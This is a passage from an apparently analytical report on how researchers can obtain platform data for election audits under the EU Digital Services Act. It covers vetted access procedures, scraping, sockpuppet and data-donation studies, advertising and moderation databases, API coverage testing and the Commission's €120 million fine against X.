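If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a legal demand that specifies the data, the form of access, and the start and end dates. The coordinator decides case by case, according to how sensitive the data is, whether the platform must send it to the researchers or the researchers must work in a secure environment run by the platform or a third party. The operator of a secure environment must log who accesses it and provide enough computing power for the project. Computing power would matter to an auditor who wanted to re-rank millions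 of videos without the suspected fake comments.

Platforms' refresh and deletion rules are one of the worst problems with the research APIs. Under the delegated act, platforms may not impose such rules if they would hinder the research, unless the reasoned request includes them. A team that received records of a covert network could therefore keep them after TikTok had removed the accounts. Platforms must also supply codebooks and changelogs, which would help researchers notice when a field's meaning changes.

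The time limits are as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator where the platform is based | 80 working days, longer in justified cases |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
| Decide on those changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Platform and coordinator | 20 working days |
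| Mediate | Platform and coordinator, with the researcher if invited | Up to 40 working days |
| Provide the data | Platform | Date set in the reasoned request |

If every step took the full time allowed, the procedure would last about 33 weeks before the platform provided any data. That estimate excludes public holidays, extensions and court cases.

### What a platform can object to

A platform can ask for changes on two grounds: that it doesn't have access to the data, or that providing it would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, such as different data that would serve the same research purpose.

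When a platform claims not to have the data, the coordinator checks whether the data doesn't exist or the platform just can't read it, for example because of encryption. When the platform claims that access would create a vulnerability, the coordinator considers how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the form of access already reduces it. According to the preamble, commercial considerations may justify changing how researchers get the data, but they don't automatically justify a refusal. If TikTok called its ranking signals a trade secret, for example, the coordinator could still demand them but require the researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement and work in a secure environment.

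A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can request mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. Halil and colleagues objected that an earlier draft let the platform choose the mediator, but the final version requires the platform and the coordinator to agree on one. Their other criticism still applies because mediation covers only disputed changes to a request. A researcher who suspects that half the users are missing from the data, as they were from Facebook's dataset for Social Science One, can't use mediation to get it checked. A researcher also can't use mediation to contest the coordinator's refusal of an application.

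### Asking for data one cannot see

A researcher who doesn't know what a platform calls its data can describe what the data records. The delegated act requires applicants to name specific attributes only "where possible". For example, a request for "the log of each time TikTok displayed a video in Romania, and whether the viewer came to it from the feed or a search" is clear enough without the name of a database table.

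Researchers can waste months if they guess wrong about which data a platform stores. Suppose a team designs its study around the ranking score of every impression, but TikTok doesn't store those scores. The team might find out only when TikTok objects, about four months after the application.

The preamble lists types of data that researchers can currently request, including individual users' exposure histories, data used to personalise recommendations, changelogs of moderation systems, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of a feature on different users. A platform would struggle to argue that Article 40(4) doesn't cover a type of data on this list, though it could still say that it had never recorded a particular item.

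Platforms must also publish data catalogues that describe the data they hold, its structure and its metadata, and suggest a suitable form of access. Bruns reports that Weller called the catalogues "underdeveloped and highly superficial". The rules partly allow this, because a catalogue need not be exhaustive and a platform may reuse documentation it wrote for advertisers or app developers.

TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* groups example datasets by systemic risk, including civic discourse and elections, which gives an election researcher a place to start. TikTok suggests providing the data through Dropbox or its Virtual Compute Environment, which releases only aggregated results, but the coordinator doesn't have to accept either option. Meta's *Other research tools and data catalogue* (2025) opens with an existing pilot programme that shares some Instagram data for research on the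 well-being of teenagers and young adults.

Platforms can edit their catalogues at any time without listing the changes, so GESIS, the institute where Weller works, has archived them since January 2026. By 19 August, its *Data Catalogue Monitor* had recorded 655 changes across 25 platforms and classed 45 as significant. These numbers are only a rough guide. A small language model helps to assess the changes, and it labelled a changed link to Pornhub's transparency reports "substantive". Bing's German page lost 45 links on 13 August and regained 44 the next day, which looks more like a loading fault than a change of policy. The archive will be more useful for checking particular claims, such as whether a platform removed a dataset from its catalogue after researchers began to request it.

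A catalogue entry is good evidence that a dataset exists, so it reduces the risk of a wasted application. But a platform may also hold data that its catalogue doesn't mention. A catalogue could also encourage researchers to accept the narrow meaning of "data" that platforms prefer, as Annabell found. The delegated act lets researchers request data that isn't listed. For an election audit they will probably have to, because platforms may have the least reason to list the most informative records.

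### The 27 requests of 2024

Halil and colleagues tested Article 40(4) well before the delegated act existed. Between March and June 2024, they sent data requests to the authorities responsible for the DSA in all 27 member states. Six requests were about platforms based in the authority's own country, such as YouTube in Ireland and Zalando in Germany. The other 21 were about Wikipedia, which had no EU base at the time according to the Commission's website, so any of the authorities could handle the request.

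None of the team's requests produced any data, although they asked only for statistics about illegal content from 2018 to 2024, such as the median time to remove it. The requests did not include personal data, which should have made approval easier.

Twenty-five authorities replied, most within two weeks, but those in Romania and Cyprus did not. The authorities in Luxembourg, Sweden and Malta first agreed to process the request and then changed their minds. Several others said they had to wait for the delegated act or for national legislation. Twelve replied that Wikipedia was now based in the Netherlands, though the Commission's website had not mentioned this when the team sent the requests. Slovenia's authority said that national law prevented it from considering a request in English.

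The experiment shows that the authorities were not ready, but it can't show how they would judge a request under the present rules. Many of the refusals had little to do with the merits of the requests, because 21 of the requests concerned a single platform that then acquired a home country. The language problem persisted, however, and researchers studying the Romanian election ran into it in February 2026.

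### The record since October 2025

Catalina Goanta, who co-wrote the study of Romanian election data, applied for TikTok data with two computer scientists on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes what happened. The team wanted to study how influencer marketing and livestreams turned political content into a source of income. They requested public posts that they could not reliably get from TikTok's API, and non-public data such as reported content and TikTok's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

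The team worked at two Dutch universities and applied through the Dutch coordinator. On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator refused. It found that the application failed five of the seven criteria:

- The team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers, because some documents were not in English or Irish.
- It had said too little about its independence from commercial interests.
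- It had not sufficiently shown that it could meet the security and confidentiality requirements.
- It had not adequately justified the data and periods requested.
- It had not explained well enough what it would publish, given the need to protect personal data.

The reasons for refusal did not include funding or the study of systemic risk, so the team must have met those criteria. The regulator therefore seems to have accepted hidden political marketing as a proper subject for a request. Most of the reasons concerned proof and safeguards, which a better-prepared team could supply.

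Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves for the refusal. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, but now regard it as "a legal procedure with an incredibly high burden of proof". They advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Universities that apply together may also need a contract on who is liable if data leaks. But the team had little official advice to follow. The Irish regulator published its guidance for applicants in February, and MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported it the day after the refusal.

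This preparation costs money that many researchers don't have. Pierri and colleagues describe a circular problem in which researchers need data access to win a grant but need funding to pursue access. Strict vetting is reasonable for records of what millions of people watched, but it may mean that the first successful applicants come from a few large universities with their own legal departments.

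Researchers have submitted far fewer applications than the regulators had reason to expect. Coimisiún na Meán surveyed 116 researchers for its *Researcher survey report* (2025). According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next*, 103 of them expected to submit a total of 602 applications in the first year. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the portal opened. At that rate, they would receive fewer than 90 in the first year. Some researchers may have found the application harder than they expected, and others may be waiting to see whether anyone succeeds.

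The applications mainly concerned social media, with topics such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying in May that no researcher had yet obtained access. In September, Weller said coordinators had still approved none. By then the 80 working days should have expired for all 49 applications, so the coordinators must have refused or extended any that the researchers had not withdrawn.

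Part of the delay probably comes from staffing in Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán (2025) was still recruiting for its vetted-researcher team, with job applications closing on 13 January 2026, eleven weeks after the portal opened. The regulator nevertheless decided Goanta's application roughly on time. Bruns reports that coordinators may ask applicants several rounds of questions before considering approval. This takes time, but it could save a good project from rejection over a missing translation.

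The authorities were able to practise vetted access in a trial that the European Digital Media Observatory ran from October 2023 with Meta, TikTok, future coordinators, and researchers from France and the Netherlands (EDMO, 2024). Even so, two and a half years later nobody had received data under the law itself.

### What it could supply for an election audit

On paper, Article 40(4) covers much of the data that an election auditor can't get from a research API. The table repeats the seven questions from the earlier table of data needs. Its second column draws on the delegated act's preamble, which lists examples of what researchers can request but doesn't limit them to those examples.

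| Question | What researchers could request | What might still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| What did people post? | Archives of moderated posts and accounts | Posts that users deleted and the platform didn't keep |
| Who saw it? | Individual exposure and engagement histories | Reliable ages and locations, if the platform only estimates them |
| Did the recommender amplify it? | Recommendation data, changelogs and A/B test results | Ranking scores that the platform never stored |
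| Did accounts act together? | Relationship networks, comments and other interactions | Instructions sent on another service; perhaps device data, if the platform raises security objections |
| Who paid? | Data on advertising, targeting and prices | Bank transfers and deals made through outside agencies |
| What did the platform do? | Moderation records and descriptions of the systems | Reasons for a decision that nobody recorded |
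| Did it change anyone's behaviour? | Exposure histories and experimental results | Votes and opinions, which researchers must collect separately |

The route would help most with the second, third and sixth rows. Exposure histories would show how many different people watched a misleading video, and moderation records would show when TikTok restricted it. The route would help less with hidden payments, because TikTok doesn't have the invoices.

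Even with complete exposure histories, researchers would find it difficult to prove an effect on voters. They would have to link the histories to survey answers, which would normally mean identifying the participants and asking for their consent. People who consent may follow politics more closely than those who refuse.

The procedure is much too slow to supply data during an election. To have TikTok data by Romania's first round on 24 November 2024, a team would have had to apply in early August, even if TikTok raised no objection and handed over the data at once. If TikTok had taken the maximum time at every stage, the team would have had to apply by early April. Few people then had any reason to ask about Georgescu. The Constitutional Court annulled the election only twelve days after the first round.

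Researchers could apply long before a scheduled election for data on every candidate, with access starting when the campaign begins. The procedure probably allows this, because the reasoned request must include a start date, but no coordinator has yet ruled on such an application. This approach would not work for a snap election.

The procedure is better suited to reviewing an election afterwards, for instance to check a platform's next risk assessment. Even then, a team can lose evidence while it waits, because researchers, unlike the Commission, can't order a platform to preserve records.

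### ChatGPT and private conversations

Researchers without access to internal data can still watch TikTok videos, but they can see very little of how people use ChatGPT, because most of its content is private conversation. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. Access to public data might cover conversations that users have published through a shared link. But people are more likely to share an answer that is funny, impressive or badly wrong, so those conversations would poorly represent ordinary use.

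An election auditor would want to know how many people asked ChatGPT about a vote, what answers they got and how often those answers were wrong. Researchers can ask ChatGPT their own questions, but they don't know which questions voters ask or how voters phrase them. ChatGPT might correctly answer "When do polling stations close in Cluj?" and still give a misleading answer to someone who types "can i vote after work tomorrow".

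Under Article 40(4), a researcher could request a random sample of election conversations from one country, with the date, the model version and the web pages ChatGPT retrieved for each. If 5% of 2,000 such conversations contained a wrong voting time, the margin of error on that figure would be about one percentage point. To find out whether ChatGPT gradually pushed people towards one party, the researcher would need each person's conversations over several weeks.

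These records can be far more sensitive than a list of videos. People may mention an illness, a debt and their vote in the same conversation, and removing their names may not hide who they are. OpenAI could reduce the risk by sorting the conversations itself and releasing only totals, but then the audit would depend on the company's judgement of which answers were wrong. A better compromise might be for the researchers to write the sorting program, run it in a secure environment and read only a small sample to check its accuracy.

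Requests for ChatGPT data will also test how well researchers can describe data they have never seen. According to Bruns, Weller notes that outsiders understand search engines' internal data much less well than social media's. A detailed data catalogue would therefore be especially valuable, but OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. If a team applied in the first week of January and every step took the full time allowed, it could not expect data before late August, months after the French presidential election due in spring 2027.

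## Can researchers collect the data in other ways?

Researchers can study what platforms show without waiting for an API or a regulator. They can copy public pages, run their own accounts, ask users for their viewing histories, or search the public databases that the DSA requires. The table matches these methods to the seven questions of an election audit.

| Method | Questions it helps to answer | Main gap | Main cost |
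|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | What people posted; partly, who saw it and whether accounts acted together | Individual exposure; posts removed before collection | Programming, storage and legal risk |
| Sockpuppet accounts | Whether the recommender amplified a candidate | Real users' behaviour and total reach | Many hours of scrolling; the platform may close the accounts |
| Data donation | Who saw it; with a survey, whether it changed behaviour | People who don't volunteer | Recruiting and paying donors |
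| Advertising repositories | Who paid | Undeclared advertising | Little beyond staff time |
| Moderation database | What the platform did | The posts themselves | Storing and processing billions of records |

### Scraping public pages

A scraper saves what a website sends to a browser. For a TikTok post, this includes the video itself, which the research API doesn't supply. An auditor who wants to hear what an influencer says about the ideal president therefore has to scrape the website as well as use the API.

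The team behind *PoliTok-DE* combined the two sources, searching the API for party names and other keywords every day. It waited four days after posting because its own tests showed that new posts took longer than the stated 48 hours to appear. Many of the posts later disappeared:

- Of 195,373 posts about the Saxon state election of 2024, 18.7% had gone within four and a half months of the vote.
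- Of 743,588 posts about the federal election of February 2025, 39.7% had gone by June 2026.

TikTok's website returns status codes for a missing post, and the team used patterns in these codes to infer whether the creator or TikTok was responsible. It concluded that creators had withdrawn 26.7% of the federal-election posts and that TikTok had acted against 13%. TikTok reports removing fewer than 1% of all videos in any quarter. The gap doesn't prove that TikTok misreports its removals, because the 13% built up over 16 months and includes posts that TikTok had restricted by age or country. But 13% is still surprisingly high, because TikTok says it makes about 94% of its removals within a day of posting, before this team could have seen the posts.

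Posts that mentioned the AfD made up 42.6% of the federal collection and 49.8% of the missing posts. About 46% of the posts that mentioned the party were missing, compared with 35% of the others. A mention may be hostile, so these figures don't measure how TikTok treats the party's supporters.

The team published only the posts' ID numbers, with a program for downloading the rest of the data from TikTok. This protects people who have deleted posts, but anyone using the list can now retrieve only about 60% of the federal-election posts.

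### The legal position of a researcher who scrapes

The most immediate problem is the platforms' terms. TikTok's research terms confine approved researchers to its official tools and forbid scraping, and Meta forbids automated collection outside its library, as Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge when discussing their own methods. A platform could close a researcher's accounts, withdraw API access or sue, so a researcher who has signed the API terms has more to lose than one who never applied.

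EU rules on computer crime mainly target people who get past a security measure, rather than those who only break a platform's terms, although national laws differ. Saving pages that any visitor can open is therefore much safer legally than evading a block. The EU's 2019 copyright directive also lets research organisations copy material for text and data mining if they have lawful access to it, and a contract can't remove that right. A platform might still argue that access isn't lawful when its terms forbid automated visits.

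The GDPR's rules for research also apply to scraped data. A scraper can easily collect the names, faces and political opinions of people who have nothing to do with the study, so the researcher has to limit what the scraper saves. It would be hard to justify copying every comment under a video just in case the comments are useful.

Article 40(12) of the DSA doesn't mention scraping. When the Commission fined X in December 2025, it objected to the company's ban on scraping, and Bekavac and Mayer report that the Commission is debating whether to recognise scraping as a legitimate form of access. For now, a qualified researcher sued by a platform for scraping has a good argument but could still lose.

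### Sockpuppet accounts

Scraping shows what is on a platform but not what the recommender system does with it. For that, researchers can use sockpuppet accounts.

Bekavac, Strecker-Bischoff and colleagues (2026) describe one such method in *Scrutinizing Systemic Risks in Personalized Recommender Systems Through Sock-Puppet Auditing of VLOPs*. Their open-source software, SOAP, also ran the two accounts in the coverage study by Bekavac and Mayer. It scrolls through a feed in sessions of about 100 posts, pausing one to ten seconds between actions. An AI model scores posts for relevance from 0 to 5, and the account likes posts based on those scores. The recommender system changes the feed in response to the likes, and the researcher can observe those changes.

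Bekavac and Mayer report that the model's scores were highly consistent when it rated the same material again (Cronbach's alpha above 0.97). Raters also agreed well on clear-cut topics, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.73, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But a badly written instruction can still produce consistently wrong scores. One worked example in their German prompt assigned a score of 1 instead of the required 0 to a video that rejected the AfD. This error probably did little harm, because 1 is also a low score.

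*Does the TikTok feed lean right?* describes a much larger election audit. Its team ran 78 automated accounts with no party preference before three German state elections in 2024 and the federal election in 2025, and collected about 561,000 videos. Between 4% and 10% of the videos were political. Political videos the accounts had not sought out were more likely to come from or support the AfD than a moderate party. Because the team kept the accounts' behaviour constant, differences in what users liked or watched can't explain the result. The AfD's advantage could still come from its supporters' activity, and the team's evidence points to networks of accounts that spread AfD material and to videos that went viral.

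The main objection to sockpuppets is that they don't behave like people. A real voter may watch half a video, search for a recipe, and return to politics later. A platform may also detect an automated account and treat it differently. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) explain that real users behave realistically but are expensive and hard to control, while sockpuppets are cheaper but often follow unrealistic scripts. They propose AI agents as a remedy. Agents could vary their behaviour more naturally, but researchers would still have to check that they resemble the voters being studied.

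Sockpuppets also require researchers to pretend to be someone else. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the legal risks of such methods and cites an experiment in which 102 bots connected with more than 8,000 Facebook users who did not know they were dealing with bots. An account that only scrolls and likes posts deceives the platform but hardly affects other users.

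The method takes time, too, as Bekavac and Mayer's 200 hours of scrolling show, although researchers can run many accounts in parallel.

### Data donated by users

Researchers can also ask real users to donate their data, which doesn't require the platform to approve the study. Under the GDPR, users can ask a platform for a copy of their own data. They download the file and upload it to a research website, where a program extracts the parts the study needs and donors can delete anything they don't want to share.

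*Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users* (Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, 2026) analysed viewing histories donated by 624 people, covering the two months before the 2025 federal election. On average, 5% of the videos were political, and the share rose as the election approached. About 1% came from traditional news media. Most of the political content matched the donors' stated preferences, and the researchers found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme or right-wing content.

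The donors were far from a random sample. The project recruited them through German news outlets and offered each a summary of their own viewing, as Bruns (2025) reports in *TikTok Users' Encounters with Political Content during the 2025 German Federal Election*. It received 981 donations, but only 688 contained a viewing history, partly because TikTok changed its file format during the study. Most donors said they had voted for the Greens or the Left, according to the University of Zurich's *Political content on tiktok* (2025). Weighting can correct the balance between parties, but the few AfD voters who volunteered may still differ from those who did not.

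Researchers can pay a survey company for a more balanced panel, but few panel members may donate their data. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* describes a German study that offered €5 for a first donation and €3 for each further one. Of 2,318 participants, 12.8% donated data from at least one platform, but only 49 of the 845 TikTok users (5.8%) donated their TikTok data. At that rate, a team would have to ask nearly 11,000 TikTok users to obtain 624 histories. Recruiting them would cost more than the donation payments, which would total about €3,000.

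Following the same people over time is harder still. Only eight of the 49 TikTok donors donated TikTok data again six months later. Donors could also delete items, but this was less of a problem for an election audit. About 13% of first-round donors removed something, mostly comments, searches and the names of accounts they followed. Nobody removed TikTok viewing history, perhaps because it consists only of links and times.

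The files also limit when researchers can collect data. TikTok usually supplies three months of viewing history but Instagram only seven days, so an Instagram study has to collect donations during the campaign. Researchers then have to look up each link to learn what the video contained, and some videos will have disappeared.

The great advantage of data donation is that researchers can link what people see to their opinions and votes. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 US elections that combined surveys with viewing histories and, for 1,771 participants, public voter records. But only 119 of the 466 TikTok files contained a viewing history.

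### Why two studies of one election disagree

The sockpuppet study found that TikTok showed AfD content more often, while the donation study found no clear right-wing skew. Both may be right, because they studied different users. TikTok may show a neutral newcomer more AfD videos because those videos are common and popular, but gradually show a Green voter more Green videos. An auditor worried about undecided first-time voters should take the sockpuppet result seriously. The donation study is better evidence of what established users watched, at least on the left.

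The results also depend on which videos researchers count. Bruns reports that in the project's earlier results, views of official party videos roughly matched the donors' voting intentions, but the AfD was considerably more prominent in other people's videos about parties. Some of those videos may have attacked the AfD.

Bruns also stresses the need to separate the supply of political content from the demand for it. *PoliTok-DE* gives a rough idea of the supply. If 42.6% of the available election posts mention the AfD, a feed that picked election posts at random would mention the party about as often, without favouring it. An auditor could therefore use that share as the baseline for measuring amplification, as long as they count the AfD's share of the feed in the same way.

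### Advertising repositories

Article 39 of the DSA requires very large platforms to maintain a searchable public repository of the advertisements they show, and to keep each one there for a year after it was last shown. Each entry must include the advertisement, the advertiser, who paid, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. With this information, an auditor can answer most questions about payment for declared advertising.

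Deals with influencers are much harder to find. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a sockpuppet study of advertising shown to minors on TikTok, criticises the Act's definition of an advertisement as too narrow because it leaves out influencer marketing. Posts that influencers declare as commercial do belong in the repository, but if an influencer is secretly paid to praise a candidate, the repository will have no entry for the post.

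Removed advertisements are another gap in the repository. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that if a platform removes an advertisement because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the repository must not show the content, the advertiser or the payer. This stops the repository from spreading a scam, but it also hides the sponsor of a banned political campaign.

That gap became more serious in October 2025, when new EU rules on political advertising took effect and Meta and Google stopped accepting such advertising in the EU. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, monitored the campaign for Hungary's 2026 election. It found that NEM, a group linked to Viktor Orbán, had spent at least €200,000 on 183 political advertisements on Meta's platforms despite the ban. Meta classified 84% of them as political, but often only after many voters had seen them. Meta's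 library gives spending and targeting details only for advertisements that Meta has classified as political, so the other 29 or so would have lacked these details.

Liberties could not find an equivalent figure for YouTube because Google's repository does not list advertisements that break the ban. An empty search result could mean that there were no such advertisements or that Google had deleted them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) is more positive about Meta, reporting that Meta had the best removal rate of the three platforms examined and an average response time of under a day. But the report also found that outsiders could not reconstruct Meta's enforcement from the public library alone.

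Even permitted advertisements may be poorly recorded. *A Year Under the DSA* compared advertising repositories with the explanations that platforms give users, and found incomplete and misattributed targeting data. Researchers can test a repository by noting advertisements in a real feed and then searching for them. The Austrian institute ÖIAT did this for *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories*. In March 2026 it could find hardly any of the advertisements in Snapchat's repository, though Snapchat improved the repository considerably in April.

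### The database of moderation decisions

Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to give the user a statement of reasons. Platforms must also send these statements to the Commission's DSA Transparency Database, which anyone can download. Each statement has up to 35 fields, including the type of restriction, the ground for it, the dates, and whether the platform used automation.

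*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.58 billion statements from eight social media platforms between March and October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections. Neither the number of decisions nor the time from posting to decision changed meaningfully around the vote, although several platforms had reported special election measures in their risk assessments.

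This doesn't show that the platforms did nothing. TikTok alone submitted 646 million statements, about 2.6 million a day. If it had removed an extra 10,000 election videos every day, its total would have risen by 0.4%, too little to notice. Tessa and colleagues also point out that preventive measures may not produce any statements.

They did find one clear sign of election-related moderation. On 11 September 2024, LinkedIn acted against many comments for election misinformation, about 45 days after people posted them. The team could identify this surge because LinkedIn used the category for civic discourse and elections. On average, platforms assigned about 41% of their statements to a catch-all category for content outside the "scope of platform service", almost the same share as a year earlier. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in the optional fields.

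Some entries in the database can't be right. On 10 May 2024, TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements that dated the moderation before the content was published. X reported that it handled every case with no delay, and 99% of them without automation, which is implausible for a company that says it mainly moderates synthetic media. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but declared none in the database.

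An auditor can't check such entries against the posts. The database has to exclude personal data, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes, and its statements don't include the posts themselves. A statement can show that a platform removed something for "harmful speech", but not whether the decision was right or how many people had already seen the post.

### Testing an API with an independent sample

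These methods can also reveal how much a research API leaves out. The test has four steps:

1. Record each post, with its ID and the time, at the moment the platform shows it.
2. Wait until the API's stated delay has passed, then look up every post.
3. Check on the public website whether the posts that the API did not return are still online.
4. Divide the number of posts found by the number shown.

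The result is the API's coverage. The third step separates posts that have disappeared from public posts that the API fails to return. Failing to return public posts is the clearer fault.

The number of posts needed depends on the margin of error. For a random sample and 95% confidence, the formula is:

**n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²**

Here p is the true coverage and e is the margin of error. The researcher doesn't know p in advance, so the safe assumption is 50%, which requires the largest sample. With a margin of three percentage points, n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 1,070 posts. If coverage is around 90%, about 385 posts are enough.

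The formula assumes that the researcher draws each post independently from everything the platform showed. Posts in one feed aren't independent, because the recommender system chose them all for the same user. If that user likes videos from small nationalist creators, the API may miss many posts in the feed for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of posts from each feed and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike posts from the same feed are than posts from different feeds. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the number of independent posts that would be equally informative.

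The table assumes a fairly modest ρ of 0.05 and coverage of 50%.

| Sample | Equivalent independent posts | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,070 posts, each from a different feed | 1,070 | 3 points |
| 1,070 posts, 10 from each of 107 feeds | 738 | 3.6 points |
| 1,050 posts, 50 from each of 21 feeds | 304 | 5.6 points |
| 1,070 posts from one feed | 20 | 22 points |
| 4,000 posts from one feed | 20 | 22 points |

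Scrolling further through one feed gives a precise figure for that feed but hardly improves the estimate for the whole platform. The researcher also can't measure ρ without several feeds to compare. Ten posts from each of a hundred varied accounts are therefore much better than a thousand from one. If political posts make up 10% of feeds, an auditor who wants the same precision for those posts alone needs about 10,700 posts in total.

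Bekavac and Mayer argue that sockpuppets don't need to behave like people for such a test, because it only compares what the platform showed with what the API returns. That is true for proving that posts are missing. But the percentage of posts the API returns depends on which posts the accounts saw, so unrealistic accounts can give the wrong percentage for ordinary users.

Approved researchers who run the test may also breach their agreements, because TikTok and Meta both restrict combining API data with data from other sources. Only the platform can draw a random sample of everything it showed users. It could do so from its exposure logs in an afternoon, and the Commission has the power to request such a sample.

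## Have regulators and courts improved access, and what else is proposed?

Regulators and courts have so far improved researchers' legal position much more than the data they receive. The European Commission has fined X over access, but X has until January 2027 to carry out its promises to the Commission. The Commission's findings against Meta and TikTok are still preliminary. A Berlin court has ordered X to open its API to one organisation.

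### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a platform had breached the DSA. Brussels Signal's *Musk's X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026) attributes about €45 million of the fine to misleading "blue checkmarks", €35 million to a poor advertising repository and €40 million to obstructing researchers.

The details became public early because the US House Judiciary Committee obtained the decision under subpoena and released a partly redacted copy on 28 January 2026, presenting it as evidence of European censorship. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) analyses the part of the decision on researchers. Marsh and Seiling both work on data access and favour more of it, but their article quotes the decision extensively.

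In that text, the European Commission (2026) examines X's conduct from 28 August 2023, when the duty first applied to X, about six months before the DSA took full effect. For five months X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7%. X told the Commission that three employees worked part-time on the requests. It sometimes left applicants without a reply for more than a month, but gave them two weeks to answer its questions.

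A low acceptance rate doesn't prove a breach, because many applicants may not have qualified. X's reasons for rejecting people are better evidence.

| X's position | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|
| Researchers outside the EU don't qualify, for data protection reasons | The research must help explain risks in the EU, but the researcher can live anywhere; X must make sure that any data transfer is lawful |
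| The project must be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU | It can include other countries where this helps to explain a risk in the EU |
| It must study how X's systems work, not how people misuse them | Research on posts and users' behaviour also counts |
| Rejected applicants can buy access | Charging for access unlawfully restricts research |
| Researchers may not scrape | A contractual ban contradicts Article 40(12) |

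The third answer matters most for election audits. Under X's interpretation, a team looking for a covert network would have counted as studying the network rather than the platform, so X could have rejected almost any study of election manipulation.

The Commission also found X's quotas too low, though it did not find a breach in how long access lasted. Successful applicants received roughly what anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. Marsh and Seiling note that the decision does not make clear how a researcher should challenge an unfounded rejection.

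### What X has promised

X had 90 working days to propose remedies on researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Its first proposals were inadequate, but the Commission accepted a revised plan in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and change its terms to let them scrape public data. It has six months to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. Free access would help small teams considerably, because they otherwise pay X for every post they retrieve.

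The European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national coordinators, took a less favourable view in its opinion of 15 June. It considered the proposed changes partially adequate but the audit measures insufficient, and therefore found the whole plan insufficient. The Commission says it then clarified several points that X must take into account.

Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, suspects that X may have made its promises mainly to avoid daily penalties. X has promised not to exclude eligible researchers "in error", which makes earlier rejections sound like honest mistakes. Samuel cites Seiling's tracker, which collects researchers' correspondence with platforms. In late July it contained no case in which X had granted a researcher direct access. That is a poor result, even though the tracker can't give a reliable acceptance rate because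 researchers with a grievance are probably more likely to contribute.

X has also promised "appropriate volumes of data". Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, object that nobody has defined "appropriate". X could approve every application within a week and still omit small accounts, or the fields that record its moderation decisions, from the data. They want the auditor to compare what the API returns with what users see, as Bekavac and Mayer did in their coverage test on Instagram and TikTok. Paid auditors have mostly checked procedures, so the Board had good reason to worry about this part of the plan.

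### The appeal

X, its parent company xAI Holdings and Elon Musk filed separate challenges at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, as Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports. *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) summarises xAI's eight arguments. Three dispute the company's liability, partly by arguing that the Commission wrongly treated Musk and his companies as a single economic entity. Another alleges that the Commission relied on evidence without disclosing it first. *X challenges EU's evidence handling in Digital Services Act court appeal* (Brandstätter and Hirst, 2026) reports X's related complaint that the Commission's conditions for viewing documents made it hard to prepare a defence.

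Only the seventh argument is about researchers. xAI contends that the Commission read duties into Article 40(12) that it does not contain. This is reasonable on some points, because the article does not mention prices, quotas or scraping. But a literal reading also counts against X. The article does not mention where researchers live, and it requires access "without undue delay", which is hard to reconcile with leaving applicants unanswered for a month.

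If xAI wins only on liability, researchers may lose little, because the decision could still stand against X. If the court accepts the seventh argument, Meta and TikTok could use the judgment to defend their own restrictions. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a researchers' association, has asked to intervene so that the court hears from the people who need the data.

X has also publicly accused the Commission of "prosecutorial bias" and of violating its rights of defence, according to GB News' *Elon Musk's X takes EU to court over £105m censorship fine*. ADF International, a legal advocacy group that supports the challenge, has called the DSA an "online censorship law". Whether or not that criticism has merit elsewhere, the finding on researchers' access doesn't require X to remove any posts.

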